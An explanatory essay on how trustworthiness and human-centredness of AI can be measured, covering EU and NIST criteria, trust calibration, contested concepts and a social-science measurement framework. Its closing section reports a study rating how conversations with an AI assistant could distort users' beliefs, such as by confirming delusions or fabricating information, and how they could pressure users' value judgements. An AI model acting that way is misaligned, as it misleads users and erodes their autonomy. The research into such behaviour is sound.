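# Measuring trustworthy and human-centered AI: why qualitative criteria are hard to quantify and how soft metrics can be validated

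## What do trustworthiness, human-centeredness and soft metrics mean?

Trustworthy AI and human-centered AI are terms for qualities that people want from an AI system beyond technical performance. Suppose a hospital is about to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines after they go home. The vendor reports that the chatbot answered 94 per cent of a set of medical test questions correctly. The hospital can check that figure because every question has an agreed answer. But the hospital will also want to know whether the chatbot respects a patient's decision against a drug or keeps pressing, whether patients can tell when to doubt an answer and ring the ward instead, whether it serves people who read poorly as well as it serves everyone else, and who answers for bad advice. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, but legislators and standards bodies now expect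 AI systems to be trustworthy and human-centered, so somebody has to judge whether a given system is.

### The official lists of requirements

Two lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, one European and one American, are common reference points. The European list comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text the following April. The guidelines name seven requirements and include a list of assessment questions, which later became the self-assessment checklist ALTAI.

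The American list appears in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST, which is now revising the framework, describes a trustworthy system as:

- valid and reliable, so that it does its intended job
- safe for life, health, property and the environment
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens
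- transparent, with someone accountable for what it does
- explainable and interpretable
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for everything else, since a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy, however private or transparent it is. The two lists overlap heavily, and the main difference is that the European panel's has separate items for human agency and oversight and for societal and environmental well-being, while NIST mentions autonomy only under privacy and human intervention mostly under safety. NIST also separates three ideas that the European panel groups under transparency. In NIST's terms, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means for the user.

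*Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications to examine how far trustworthiness can be measured. Its six headings differ slightly from the panel's seven, but they are close enough to compare side by side.

| Requirement of the EU expert group | What it covers | State of measurement, after Kowald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, resilience, reproducibility, a fallback plan | Established metrics for accuracy; many separate tests of robustness, no unified notion of it |
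| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access | Mathematical guarantees; success rates of test attacks |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of unfair bias, access regardless of disability | Many metrics, often in conflict with one another |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanations suited to the audience, disclosure that one is dealing with an AI | Automatic metrics for some properties of explanations; user studies for their usefulness |
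| Accountability | Responsibility, auditability, redress | Frameworks and guiding questions; incomplete standards and metrics |
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by people, proper oversight | Tests of users' knowledge, observation of oversight; no established measure of agency itself |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all, including future generations; sustainability | No separate assessment in the review |

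Even the top row requires judgement. Kowald and colleagues point out that computing an accuracy metric is easy, but choosing the right one and setting its threshold is much harder. If two in every hundred messages to the hospital's chatbot describe an emergency, a chatbot that never sends anyone to hospital will classify 98 per cent of messages correctly, but its recall, the share of real emergencies it catches, will be zero. Fairness also has metrics, but they can conflict. The hospital might want the chatbot to refer the same share of men and women to a nurse, or to miss the same share of emergencies in both groups. If emergencies are more common in one group, a chatbot that catches every emergency and raises no false alarms will miss the same share in both groups, namely none, but will refer a larger share of one group to a nurse.

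Kowald and colleagues judge that human agency is probably the hardest of these concepts to verify, and they propose building up to it in steps. An evaluator would first check whether patients know enough about AI to use the chatbot sensibly, then whether the chatbot makes its workings and the effects of a patient's choices understandable, and then whether people actually oversee it in an engaged way. The evaluator would assess agency itself last, and they suggest that its absence may be easier to establish than its presence. An evaluator can notice a chatbot that steers patients away from a choice they had made, but it is much less clear what would count as proof that no such steering occurs.

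*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), by ETH Zurich, the institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, gives a rough count of the gap. It attempts to translate the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, into tests for language models. It derives eighteen technical requirements from the Act and, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for assessing language models in use, connects twelve of them to public benchmarks. These numbers reflect one team's reading, which has no official standing, and another team might well have divided the requirements differently. But any team would face the problem that the Act uses terms such as "appropriate traceability and explainability", and no benchmark score can settle how much is appropriate.

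### Three readings of "human-centered"

The term "human-centered" is older than today's chatbots. It comes from ergonomics and the design of interactive systems. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019) is the international standard for such design, which ISO confirmed as current in 2025, and its examples include vending machines and automated banking. It defines human-centred design as an approach that makes systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge about human factors. A system is usable in this sense if particular users, in a particular setting, can reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction.

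Under the standard's six principles, designers start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and surroundings, involve users throughout, let evaluation with users drive the design, work in repeated rounds, consider the user's whole experience, and bring several disciplines into the team. ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to include people who are affected without being users in the ordinary sense. In the hospital, these would include a patient's relatives, who may never open the chatbot but will still live with the results of its advice.

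European lawmakers use "human-centric" in a broader sense. Under *Article 1* of the AI Act, part of the law's purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Among the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* describes AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. *Recital 27* refers to the expert group's seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. It explains one of them, human agency and oversight, as respect for dignity and autonomy together with appropriate human control.

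"Human-centered" can mean at least three things: that a system was designed with its users, that it is good for them, or that it remains under human control. A system can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, a vendor might test every prototype of a hospital chatbot with patients and choose the reassuring version they prefer, but that version may lead some of them to see a doctor too late. Another chatbot might improve patients' health while nobody is in a position to correct it. A third might be under close human control, with a nurse approving every message before it goes out, even though patients had no say in how it works.

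The evidence needed for each claim also differs. A vendor can show that a product was designed with users by producing records of who took part, what they tried and what changed as a result. Showing that it is good for users requires finding out how patients fare. Showing that people control it requires examining how it is used in practice, because forms of control vary. A human is "in the loop" when a person can intervene in individual decisions, as when a physician reviews each diagnosis that a system suggests, and "on the loop" when a person monitors the system and steps in only if needed. A vendor who calls a product human-centered because of its design workshops has therefore not yet shown that it is good for users or under human control.

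### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Maria, a patient at the hospital, takes a blood thinner. Late one evening, she asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It advises her not to and suggests that she speak to a pharmacist. This exchange raises four separate issues that researchers often treat as one.

The chatbot's actual trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, such as whether it handles such questions competently and whether it works in the patient's interest or the vendor's. These properties don't depend on what Maria knows about them. Perceived trustworthiness is her estimate of them, which may be wrong. She may have based it on a week of good answers about vitamins or on the chatbot's confident tone. Trust is her attitude toward the chatbot. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) adopts the field's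 most common definition, from the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Maria's situation fits this definition because she cannot check the answer herself and a bleed could do her serious harm. Reliance is what she does, such as leaving the ibuprofen in the cupboard because of the chatbot's answer.

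A person's attitude towards a system may not match their behaviour. Maria may distrust the chatbot but follow its advice because nobody at the ward answers the phone. Or she may trust it fully and still call the pharmacist because her daughter insists. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study which records only behaviour has not really measured trust.

A hospital should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system actually is. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, and too little leads people to ignore a useful tool. If the chatbot is poor at questions about drug interactions, Maria ought to distrust it on that subject. A rise in trust is therefore not good news in itself. If the hospital's patient survey shows higher trust after a redesign, the redesign may have made the chatbot better, or only more persuasive.

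The confusion is common even among specialists. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. Some measured "trustworthiness" by asking people to rate a system, some by counting how often participants agreed with its answers, and some with technical scores such as precision and recall. In the terms above, the ratings capture perceptions or attitudes, agreement is a sign of reliance, and only the technical scores directly measure the system. The study also found that 34 of the 43 papers made no explicit attempt at verification or validation. That is a high number for a field that studies whether systems merit trust, though it probably makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it is, because about a third of the papers were normative rather than empirical.

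### From abstract qualities to soft metrics

Psychologists have long dealt with qualities of this kind, and four of their terms are useful here. A construct is an abstract quality, such as trust or autonomy, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. An indicator is an observable variable that researchers take as a sign of the construct, such as Maria's answer to a survey question. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across repetitions, questions or raters. Validity, on which there are competing theories, is roughly the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Here, reliability and validity describe the measurement, whereas NIST's "valid and reliable" describes the AI system, so a questionnaire about a chatbot can be reliable even if the chatbot often breaks down.

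A soft metric is a score for a qualitative criterion, based on human judgement or on a model used in its place. The term is informal. A technical benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scoring rule, like the test on which the hospital's chatbot scored 94 per cent.

Soft metrics include questionnaire scores, pairwise preferences and rubric scores. One questionnaire in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is the Human-Computer Trust Scale, in which users rate how strongly they agree with nine statements about how risky, competent and benevolent a system seems. The catalogue lists the scale as empirically validated, but the OECD says it does not vet or endorse the entries, so a listing does not prove quality. For a pairwise preference, patients might see two replies to the same question and pick the one they find more respectful. A chatbot's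 score is the share of comparisons in which patients pick its reply. A rubric score is based on written criteria. A nurse might read a hundred conversations and give each from 0 to 2 points for "acknowledges the patient's decision", or the hospital might give the same instructions to a large language model, which then serves as an LLM judge.

Benchmarks depend on human judgement, as soft metrics do. Somebody chose the questions in a medical benchmark and decided which answers count as right. NIST calls for human judgement in choosing metrics for trustworthiness and in setting their thresholds. With a benchmark, people exercise most of their judgement before the test begins, and scoring is then mechanical, whereas a soft metric also requires judgement each time someone produces a score.

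Several groups want such numbers, for different decisions. A developer wants to know which of two versions to release, or where a product is losing its users' confidence. A buyer has to decide whether to accept a product, and ISO recommends evaluating it with users at that point to confirm that it meets its requirements. An organisation that already owns a system has to decide whether to put it into use, and for whom. NIST wants that decision to be based on an assessment of the trustworthiness characteristics in context, weighed with risks, costs and benefits and informed by a broad set of interested parties. Certifiers and regulators need evidence that is credible outside the organisation that produced it.

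Some of these decisions require more of a score than others. If patients rate the chatbot's benevolence at 4.1 out of 5 and rated the previous version at 3.6, the developer has some reason to prefer the new version, provided that similar patients rated both. The hospital has a harder problem because it must know whether 4.1 is good enough for people who take blood thinners. A certifier would also have to know whether 4.1 means the same in this hospital as in another with older patients and a different language.

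## Why are these criteria hard to turn into numbers?

Researchers have produced dozens of metrics for some of the official criteria and none for others. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) looked for metrics for each of the EU expert group's seven requirements. Their search returned 971 papers, and their findings draw on 63 publications. Fairness had the most metrics, followed by robustness and safety, while privacy and transparency had a handful each. They found no metrics for human agency and oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being, although they suggest counting a model's computing operations as a rough measure of the resources it uses.

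Where criteria exist, they vary from paper to paper. In *Ethical AI Governance* (2024), a companion review of evaluation methods, McCormack and Bendechache examined 392 papers and based their findings on 34. Criteria were inconsistent even between similar industries that used similar methods. The most common methods were conceptual, meaning they were untested or lacked the detail needed to carry them out. In their review of AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra and colleagues narrowed 241 articles containing the word "trustworthiness" to 43 and found seven different conceptions of it in those 43. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of them and safety in only three, even though safety is on both official lists.

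McCormack and Bendechache attribute much of this difficulty to the field's immaturity, which research and standardisation could fix. Privacy supports their view, because it was as vague as agency until computer scientists gave one part of it an exact definition, called differential privacy. Under this definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. Perhaps somebody will do the same for a part of agency. But some of the obstacles have little to do with the field being young, and they weaken a score in different ways.

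### Contested meanings

People have argued for centuries about what counts as art or democracy, and better data has not ended the argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, held that such disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence on each side, even though argument cannot resolve them. He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style, such as bowling with speed, direction or spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, but there are no points or judges to decide this, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. They may all agree on which team has the largest following, but that doesn't settle who plays best.

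For Gallie, a concept of this kind has four main features. It expresses approval of an achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank the importance of those parts differently, and new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as achieving it. The people who use the concept also know that others contest their use of it.

Respect for a patient's autonomy fits this description. One nurse thinks the chatbot respects Maria if it gives her the facts and lets her decide. Another thinks respect includes arguing with her when she is about to harm herself. Both value respect, and each would accept that the other has a point.

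Gallie anticipated the objection that such people may be using one word for two things, in which case using two words would end the dispute. He replied that the dispute is genuine if both sides take their idea from a common exemplar, whose authority they accept, but weigh its features differently. The nurses' dispute could pass this test, since each nurse might appeal to the same good doctor. The dispute over "human-centered" probably fails it, since most of the disagreement disappears once each of the term's three meanings has its own name.

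Trustworthiness is harder to define. Mehrotra and colleagues found that some papers tie it to transparency, while others tie it to proven reliability, even if the system is opaque. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and described the guidelines as ethics washing, the use of ethical language as cover. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that some philosophers agree that people cannot trust something that has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, while others adapt theories of trust to include AI.

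Qualities with contested meanings can still be scored. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, compares Gallie's championship to arguments in medical education over "competence" and "professionalism", and medical schools still pass and fail students every year. But a score for a contested quality reflects one side's use of the word, so the people who publish the score should define the word, and they often don't. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that about three quarters of the articles its reviewers sought out did not define appropriate trust or any related concept. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem with technical benchmarks, since more than half of the 445 in one review had a contested definition or none.

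Language models have made it easier to overlook this step. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out that a researcher can now ask a model for many plausible rubrics for the same concept, each with slightly different boundaries. One rubric for "respects the patient's decision" might deduct a point whenever the chatbot repeats a warning, while another might require it to repeat the warning once. By picking a rubric, the hospital would be choosing between the two nurses' views of respect, though it might think it was only choosing how to measure it.

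### Value judgements inside descriptions

Suppose the vendor reports that a new version of the chatbot increases patients' autonomy. Unlike a report that the new version answers faster, this is what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a mixed claim. A mixed claim asserts a causal or statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for the person), political or aesthetic judgement. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Before testing it, psychologists have to decide whether well-being is a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or good functioning.

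Values also influence which topics researchers study and how much evidence a regulator wants before acting on a suspected side effect. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims are a separate case, because the value judgement is part of the definition of what is measured. Doubling the number of patients in the vendor's trial would make its estimate more precise but would not remove this judgement, so a critic who thinks the questionnaire measures convenience rather than autonomy would have no more reason to accept the result.

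The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid such judgements, a proposal Alexandrova rejects. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging the thing by it, from estimating, which means only finding out how far the thing has the features of that ideal. An evaluator could then estimate how closely the chatbot fits a published definition of autonomy and let others judge whether the definition is a good one. This division of labour is sensible for a testing laboratory, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because the hospital wanted to know about autonomy and now has to judge the definition for itself.

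Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science and have researchers expose the value judgements in their measures, check whether those judgements hold up when people disagree, and consult the relevant parties. Checking for disagreement can sometimes settle a practical question quickly. If the new version scores higher under both nurses' ideas of respect, the hospital can prefer it without deciding which nurse is right. If the two ideas give opposite rankings, the hospital's choice depends on a value judgement that further testing cannot settle.

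### Different settings, different users

If a vendor quotes one hospital's benevolence rating for a chatbot in a brochure for another hospital, the rating may mislead, because people's view of a chatbot depends partly on what they use it for. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes a Japanese study in which people initially trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parental support, where they wanted empathy and judgement of the situation, than with questions about sorting waste.

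The standards a system should meet also depend on its use. McCormack and Bendechache conclude that a medical device and a credit-lending algorithm need different metrics and thresholds. They describe researchers who found no existing fairness metric suitable for their case and had to develop one, even in mortgage lending, where work on fairness is most advanced. Mehrotra and colleagues note that in criminal justice, a legitimate procedure matters as much as an accurate result.

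Engineers, legal experts and patients also need different kinds of transparency. Laux and colleagues point out that people from groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that everyone else accepts. If a patient from one of these groups gives the chatbot a low rating despite its certificates, the hospital shouldn't treat her rating as noise.

These problems are a stronger argument against reusing a score in a new setting than against scoring at all. Doctors measure blood pressure even though they interpret the same reading differently in different patients. But the second hospital will need new evidence from its own patients, which costs money, and vendors will be tempted to offer marketing material instead.

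### Components without a common unit

Trustworthiness has several components, and improving one can make another worse. With differential privacy, for example, a system achieves stronger privacy (a smaller ε) by adding more randomness, which reduces accuracy. Researchers can measure this trade-off precisely, but the measurements don't determine how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a given amount of privacy.

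The components do not always conflict. McCormack and Bendechache cite work in which more robust systems also tended to be fairer. But even components that don't conflict may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. An overall score then depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one chatbot scores 90 out of 100 for safety and 60 for respecting patients' decisions, while a rival scores 75 and 80. With equal weights, the rival wins by 77.5 to 75. If safety counts double, the first chatbot wins by 80 to about 77.

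Mehrotra and colleagues believe there is no single correct way to put such characteristics on a common scale. They also doubt that one can just add a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness together. The hospital can still choose between the chatbots, as people often choose between unlike goods. But to calculate a single total, it must decide how much weight to give each characteristic, and the total doesn't show those decisions. Sometimes one chatbot is better on every characteristic, and then the hospital doesn't need weights.

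### No true value

Respect and benevolence can't be scored against a set of correct answers, whereas the vendor's medical test can. More generally, Mehrotra and colleagues note that nobody knows what level of trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score corresponds to.

This is a particular problem for calibrated trust, which by definition compares trust with trustworthiness. If patients' trust in the chatbot averages 4.1 out of 5, the hospital can't tell whether that is too high without rating the chatbot's trustworthiness on a comparable scale, and no such scale exists. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) link problems in defining and measuring trust to results that are inconsistent or hard to compare, and they question how much a numerical value for trust helps people who design real systems.

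These criteria are easier to measure when the question is narrow. Pharmacists can mark each of a hospital chatbot's answers about drug interactions as right or wrong, and the hospital can then check whether patients follow the right answers more often than the wrong ones. Measuring broader qualities is more like measuring pain. A doctor has no true value to compare with a patient's "seven out of ten", but can still see whether the number falls after treatment and whether the patient starts to walk again. Evaluators of broader qualities also have no true value to compare with a score, so they have to rely on slower, indirect checks like these.

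### Effects beyond the test

Some of the most important effects develop over many conversations. If patients get used to asking the chatbot, they may stop ringing the ward, and the nurses may get worse at recognizing which patients are in trouble. A rater who scores a hundred transcripts will not find this, because the transcripts don't record what happens on the ward. The EU's ALTAI checklist includes questions about dependence and addiction, and McCormack and Bendechache list effects on jobs, culture and disinformation among the things to evaluate. But they found only discussion of these effects, and no way to quantify them.

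An AI system may affect people who don't use it. HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026), an EU project's report on a research workshop that October, mentions a study of project managers whose staff work with language models. The managers may no longer be able to tell what an employee produced and what the AI did, or how much confidence to place in either. Testing the model alone would miss this problem. Researchers at the same workshop were still asking how to turn resilience, a far more technical quality, into concrete metrics for systems made up of several AI agents.

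Trust changes over time too, particularly after a failure, and Mehrotra and colleagues call for longer studies of it. Such studies are difficult mostly for practical reasons. The hospital knows what it wants to count, such as calls to the ward and emergency readmissions. But it would also need comparable wards without the chatbot to tell whether the chatbot caused any change, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

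### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by asking only whether a system's remaining risks are acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission took this approach in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act and treated acceptable risk as trustworthiness. The proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks, required the residual risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on conformity assessments before sale to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

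Laux and colleagues object that acceptability is itself a value judgement, and that the proposal left most of it to developers, who have a product to sell. Many developers of high-risk systems could choose between assessing themselves and hiring an outside body, while citizens, who would live with the risks, had little part in the judgement. Laux and colleagues also hold that trustworthiness depends on continuing controls, communication and accountability, both for the system and for the institution that uses it, so it is not a yes-or-no property fixed when the system goes on sale. A label can also raise trust without improving anything. People tend to trust a decision more when they hear that a human is involved, and this could be true even if that human has almost no influence on the outcome.

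Their argument is more conceptual than empirical. Of the 541 papers in their review of the literature on AI in public services, only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none of those had participants from the EU. The review therefore provides little evidence about what makes Europeans trust a system, but the distinction between acceptable and trustworthy doesn't depend on that evidence.

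The EU AI Act has changed since it was proposed, but according to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the adopted version still assigns signs of trustworthiness based on risk, and high-risk systems carry the CE mark to show that they conform. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust.

When a score has a pass mark, a pass means that somebody found the remaining risk acceptable, so a patient needs to know who decided that and whose risks they considered. The pass also needs a date, because the system and its surroundings will change. The argument is a much stronger criticism of the word "trustworthy" than of the assessments. Regulators have to set some threshold, and a chatbot with unacceptable risks does not deserve anyone's trust. A certificate stating that a product met certain requirements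 in March would avoid most of the criticism.

### Should some criteria stay in words?

These difficulties might be a reason to leave some qualities unscored. Carol Smith makes a moderate version of this case in *Letting Go of the Numbers*, a short paper from Carnegie Mellon University that asks readers to let go of only "some of" the numbers. She considers trust too complex, transient and personal to measure easily. She thinks that a system's trustworthiness can be measured, but that numbers alone give an incomplete picture of it. For example, usage logs might show that older patients give up on the chatbot after two conversations, but the hospital would have to talk to them to learn why. Smith offers no data, but she argues convincingly for adding interviews and observation to the scores.

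A more serious worry is that a number can hide a decision. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that psychologists test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and so turn the philosophical problem of what well-being is into a technical one. The value judgements are still there, but nobody has to defend them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter makes a similar point about public life, arguing that officials who face outside suspicion turn to numbers partly because numbers let them decide without seeming to. A hospital that buys the chatbot with the higher "autonomy score" could be doing the same. Publishing scores also encourages people to game them. Yet Alexandrova believes that a science of well-being can be both value-laden and objective, so she is objecting to careless measurement.

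The usual reply is that somebody will make the decision anyway. If the hospital refuses to score respect for patients, its purchasing committee will still compare two chatbots, perhaps based on a good demonstration. A patients' group can challenge each line of a rubric more easily than an impression nobody wrote down. McCormack and Bendechache add a legal reason for being explicit, which is that the AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to document and justify their performance metrics. They found that many of the researchers in their survey never explained why they had chosen their metrics. Mehrotra and colleagues want developers to justify which attributes they measure and how they combine them.

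This reply is a good argument for written criteria, but a written criterion doesn't have to produce a number. People can challenge the rule "The chatbot must not reopen a decision unless there is new medical information" whether or not anyone counts the violations. Counting helps when there is too much material to read or when a difference is too small to notice. No committee could tell from reading transcripts that violations had fallen from 3 per cent of conversations to 2. But if the chatbot talks one patient out of a carefully made decision, the hospital should read that conversation in full, because an average would hide it. For now, the hospital would do better to count reopened decisions and describe the rest in words than to publish an overall autonomy score of 82.

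## How does a broad criterion become a measurable indicator?

A hospital that wants to count how often its chatbot reopens a patient's decision must first define "reopen". Suppose Maria has decided to stop taking a drug, and the chatbot mentions the risk again while answering a question about her diet. Nurses might disagree about whether that counts. Political scientists face the same problem when they score countries for democracy, and in 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier set out explicit stages for turning a concept into a score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt these stages to generative AI systems in *Position*. They argue that evaluating these systems is a problem of social science measurement, because the qualities being measured are abstract and often contested.

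### From a concept to a number

The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term, and the systematized concept is the explicit definition that evaluators choose from among these meanings. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce numbers, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the measurements are the numbers themselves. Choosing the definition is called systematization, and turning it into instruments is called operationalization. Evaluators then apply the instruments to data, interrogate the results, and return to any earlier level if needed.

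Wallach and colleagues use the example of language model outputs that demean social groups. At first, this covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. Evaluators might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition under which text is demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition still doesn't specify how to recognize an offensive association in a text, so two careful people could disagree about most borderline sentences.

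The evaluators therefore continue until they reach features that a reader can point to in an output. In the example, these features are linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, measured by how many times it occurs in an output. Systematization ends with a rule for combining the indicators. Here the evaluators add the counts, so an output with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3.

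Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Wallach's, worked out the patterns in detail in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory separates what a speaker does in saying something from what happens as a result. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request. If someone then passes it, that is a result. Corvi and colleagues define demeaning text by what the text does, and they list twenty patterns that stigmatize a group, set it apart, reduce it to a few features or dehumanize it. An evaluator can find these patterns by reading outputs. Another taxonomy counts an effect on people, reduced participation in public life, among the harms of such text, but Corvi and colleagues reply that nobody can measure this from outputs alone. Measuring it would probably take studies of people's behaviour over time.

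Because the list is this specific, people can dispute what is on it. One of the twenty patterns is praising a group for being so brave in the face of adversity, which many well-meaning writers would not consider demeaning. People can also dispute the rule of addition, because a complaint that a group is always whining and a threat to skewer its members are both examples of dehumanizing patterns, and each would add one point.

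Evaluators begin operationalization by deciding who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at recognizing them, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost the least but need more training. The evaluators then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run pilots to find ambiguities. They could also use software. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the paper, proposed a classifier that marks each pattern as present or absent. If an output compares disabled people to animals five times, the annotators will record a 5 and the classifier will record only "present", although both started from the same patterns.

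Evaluators need outputs to apply the instruments to, and their choice of outputs affects what the score means. They should sample ordinary use if they want to know how often an ordinary user will meet demeaning text, or outputs from attacks on the system if they want to build defences. A new system has no users to sample, and Wallach and colleagues warn against simply feeding it messages that people sent to an older one, because what people type depends on the previous reply. The hospital would have this problem if it tested a new chatbot on last year's conversations. It could use simulated patients instead, but it would have to check that they behave like real ones.

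Interrogation covers several kinds of evidence about validity, from whether the measure looks reasonable to whether it predicts what it should. It also helps evaluators tell whether a fault lies in the definition or the instrument. If a colleague notices that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is wrong, and better annotators will not help. A bug that leaves one indicator out of the sum is a fault in the instrument, though the definition may be fine. In practice, evaluators go back and forth between the two, and may revise a definition because it is too expensive to apply.

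### Why the separation lets more people take part

Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about whether a definition reflects what people want it to, from operational debates, about whether the measurement instruments follow the definition. They think machine-learning researchers often conflate the two by going straight from the background concept to an instrument. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, crowdworkers received only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group counts as one. Anyone who wanted to object to their decisions would have had to reconstruct them from the data.

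An explicit definition makes the objection much easier to raise. In their 2024 version, Wallach and colleagues contrast two ways of understanding hate speech, as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A sentence saying that a group should not be allowed to vote, with no call for violence, is hate speech only on the second understanding. A lawyer or a member of that group can argue about this without knowing how a classifier works. Similarly, Maria could tell the hospital that a single repeated warning doesn't bother her but a third one does. She would have little to say about a classifier's decision threshold, even if it settled the same question.

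The separation is imperfect. Wallach and colleagues discuss tests of whether a model repeats its training data, in which somebody must decide whether a match of 30 consecutive tokens (short pieces of text) is enough or whether it takes 50. This technical choice affects what the results mean in a copyright dispute. Annotators will also meet sentences that nobody foresaw, and whoever decides how to classify them extends the definition. The hospital should therefore consult patients again after the pilot, not only at the start. It would also have to listen to them, which no framework can guarantee. Wallach and colleagues accept that better measurements do not automatically lead to better policy.

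### A real case: disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a human-centered quality through all these stages. To find out whether AI assistants empower or disempower their users, they examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025.

Empowerment can mean having money, rights, skills or influence over public life. Sharma and colleagues were interested in all of these, but privacy restrictions limited them to analysing single conversations. They therefore asked what it means to be empowered within any given situation, since even a prisoner can understand his circumstances or be deceived about them. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their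 own, or their actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her to rank economic needs above nature when that isn't her real view. Or she might see the facts clearly and care about the forest, but the public comment she asks the assistant to write might not express her view.

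This narrower definition covers only what happens to a person on one occasion, so losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues also could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so the study misses effects that build up slowly, although they expect repeated small distortions to compound.

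A second narrowing was made because transcripts seldom show what people truly value, so a rater cannot tell whether a user's action betrayed her values. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation creates, and treated actual disempowerment separately. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about her illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves impeccably. As with demeaning text, the team mostly measured something visible in the conversation and left its effects on people largely unmeasured. A high rating may therefore describe a harmless conversation, such as one in which someone asks for a break-up message and gets exactly the words she was looking for.

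The raters used four levels, from none through mild and moderate to severe. The upper two levels look roughly like this:

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI validates a questionable belief or fails to challenge a misperception | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI |
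| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

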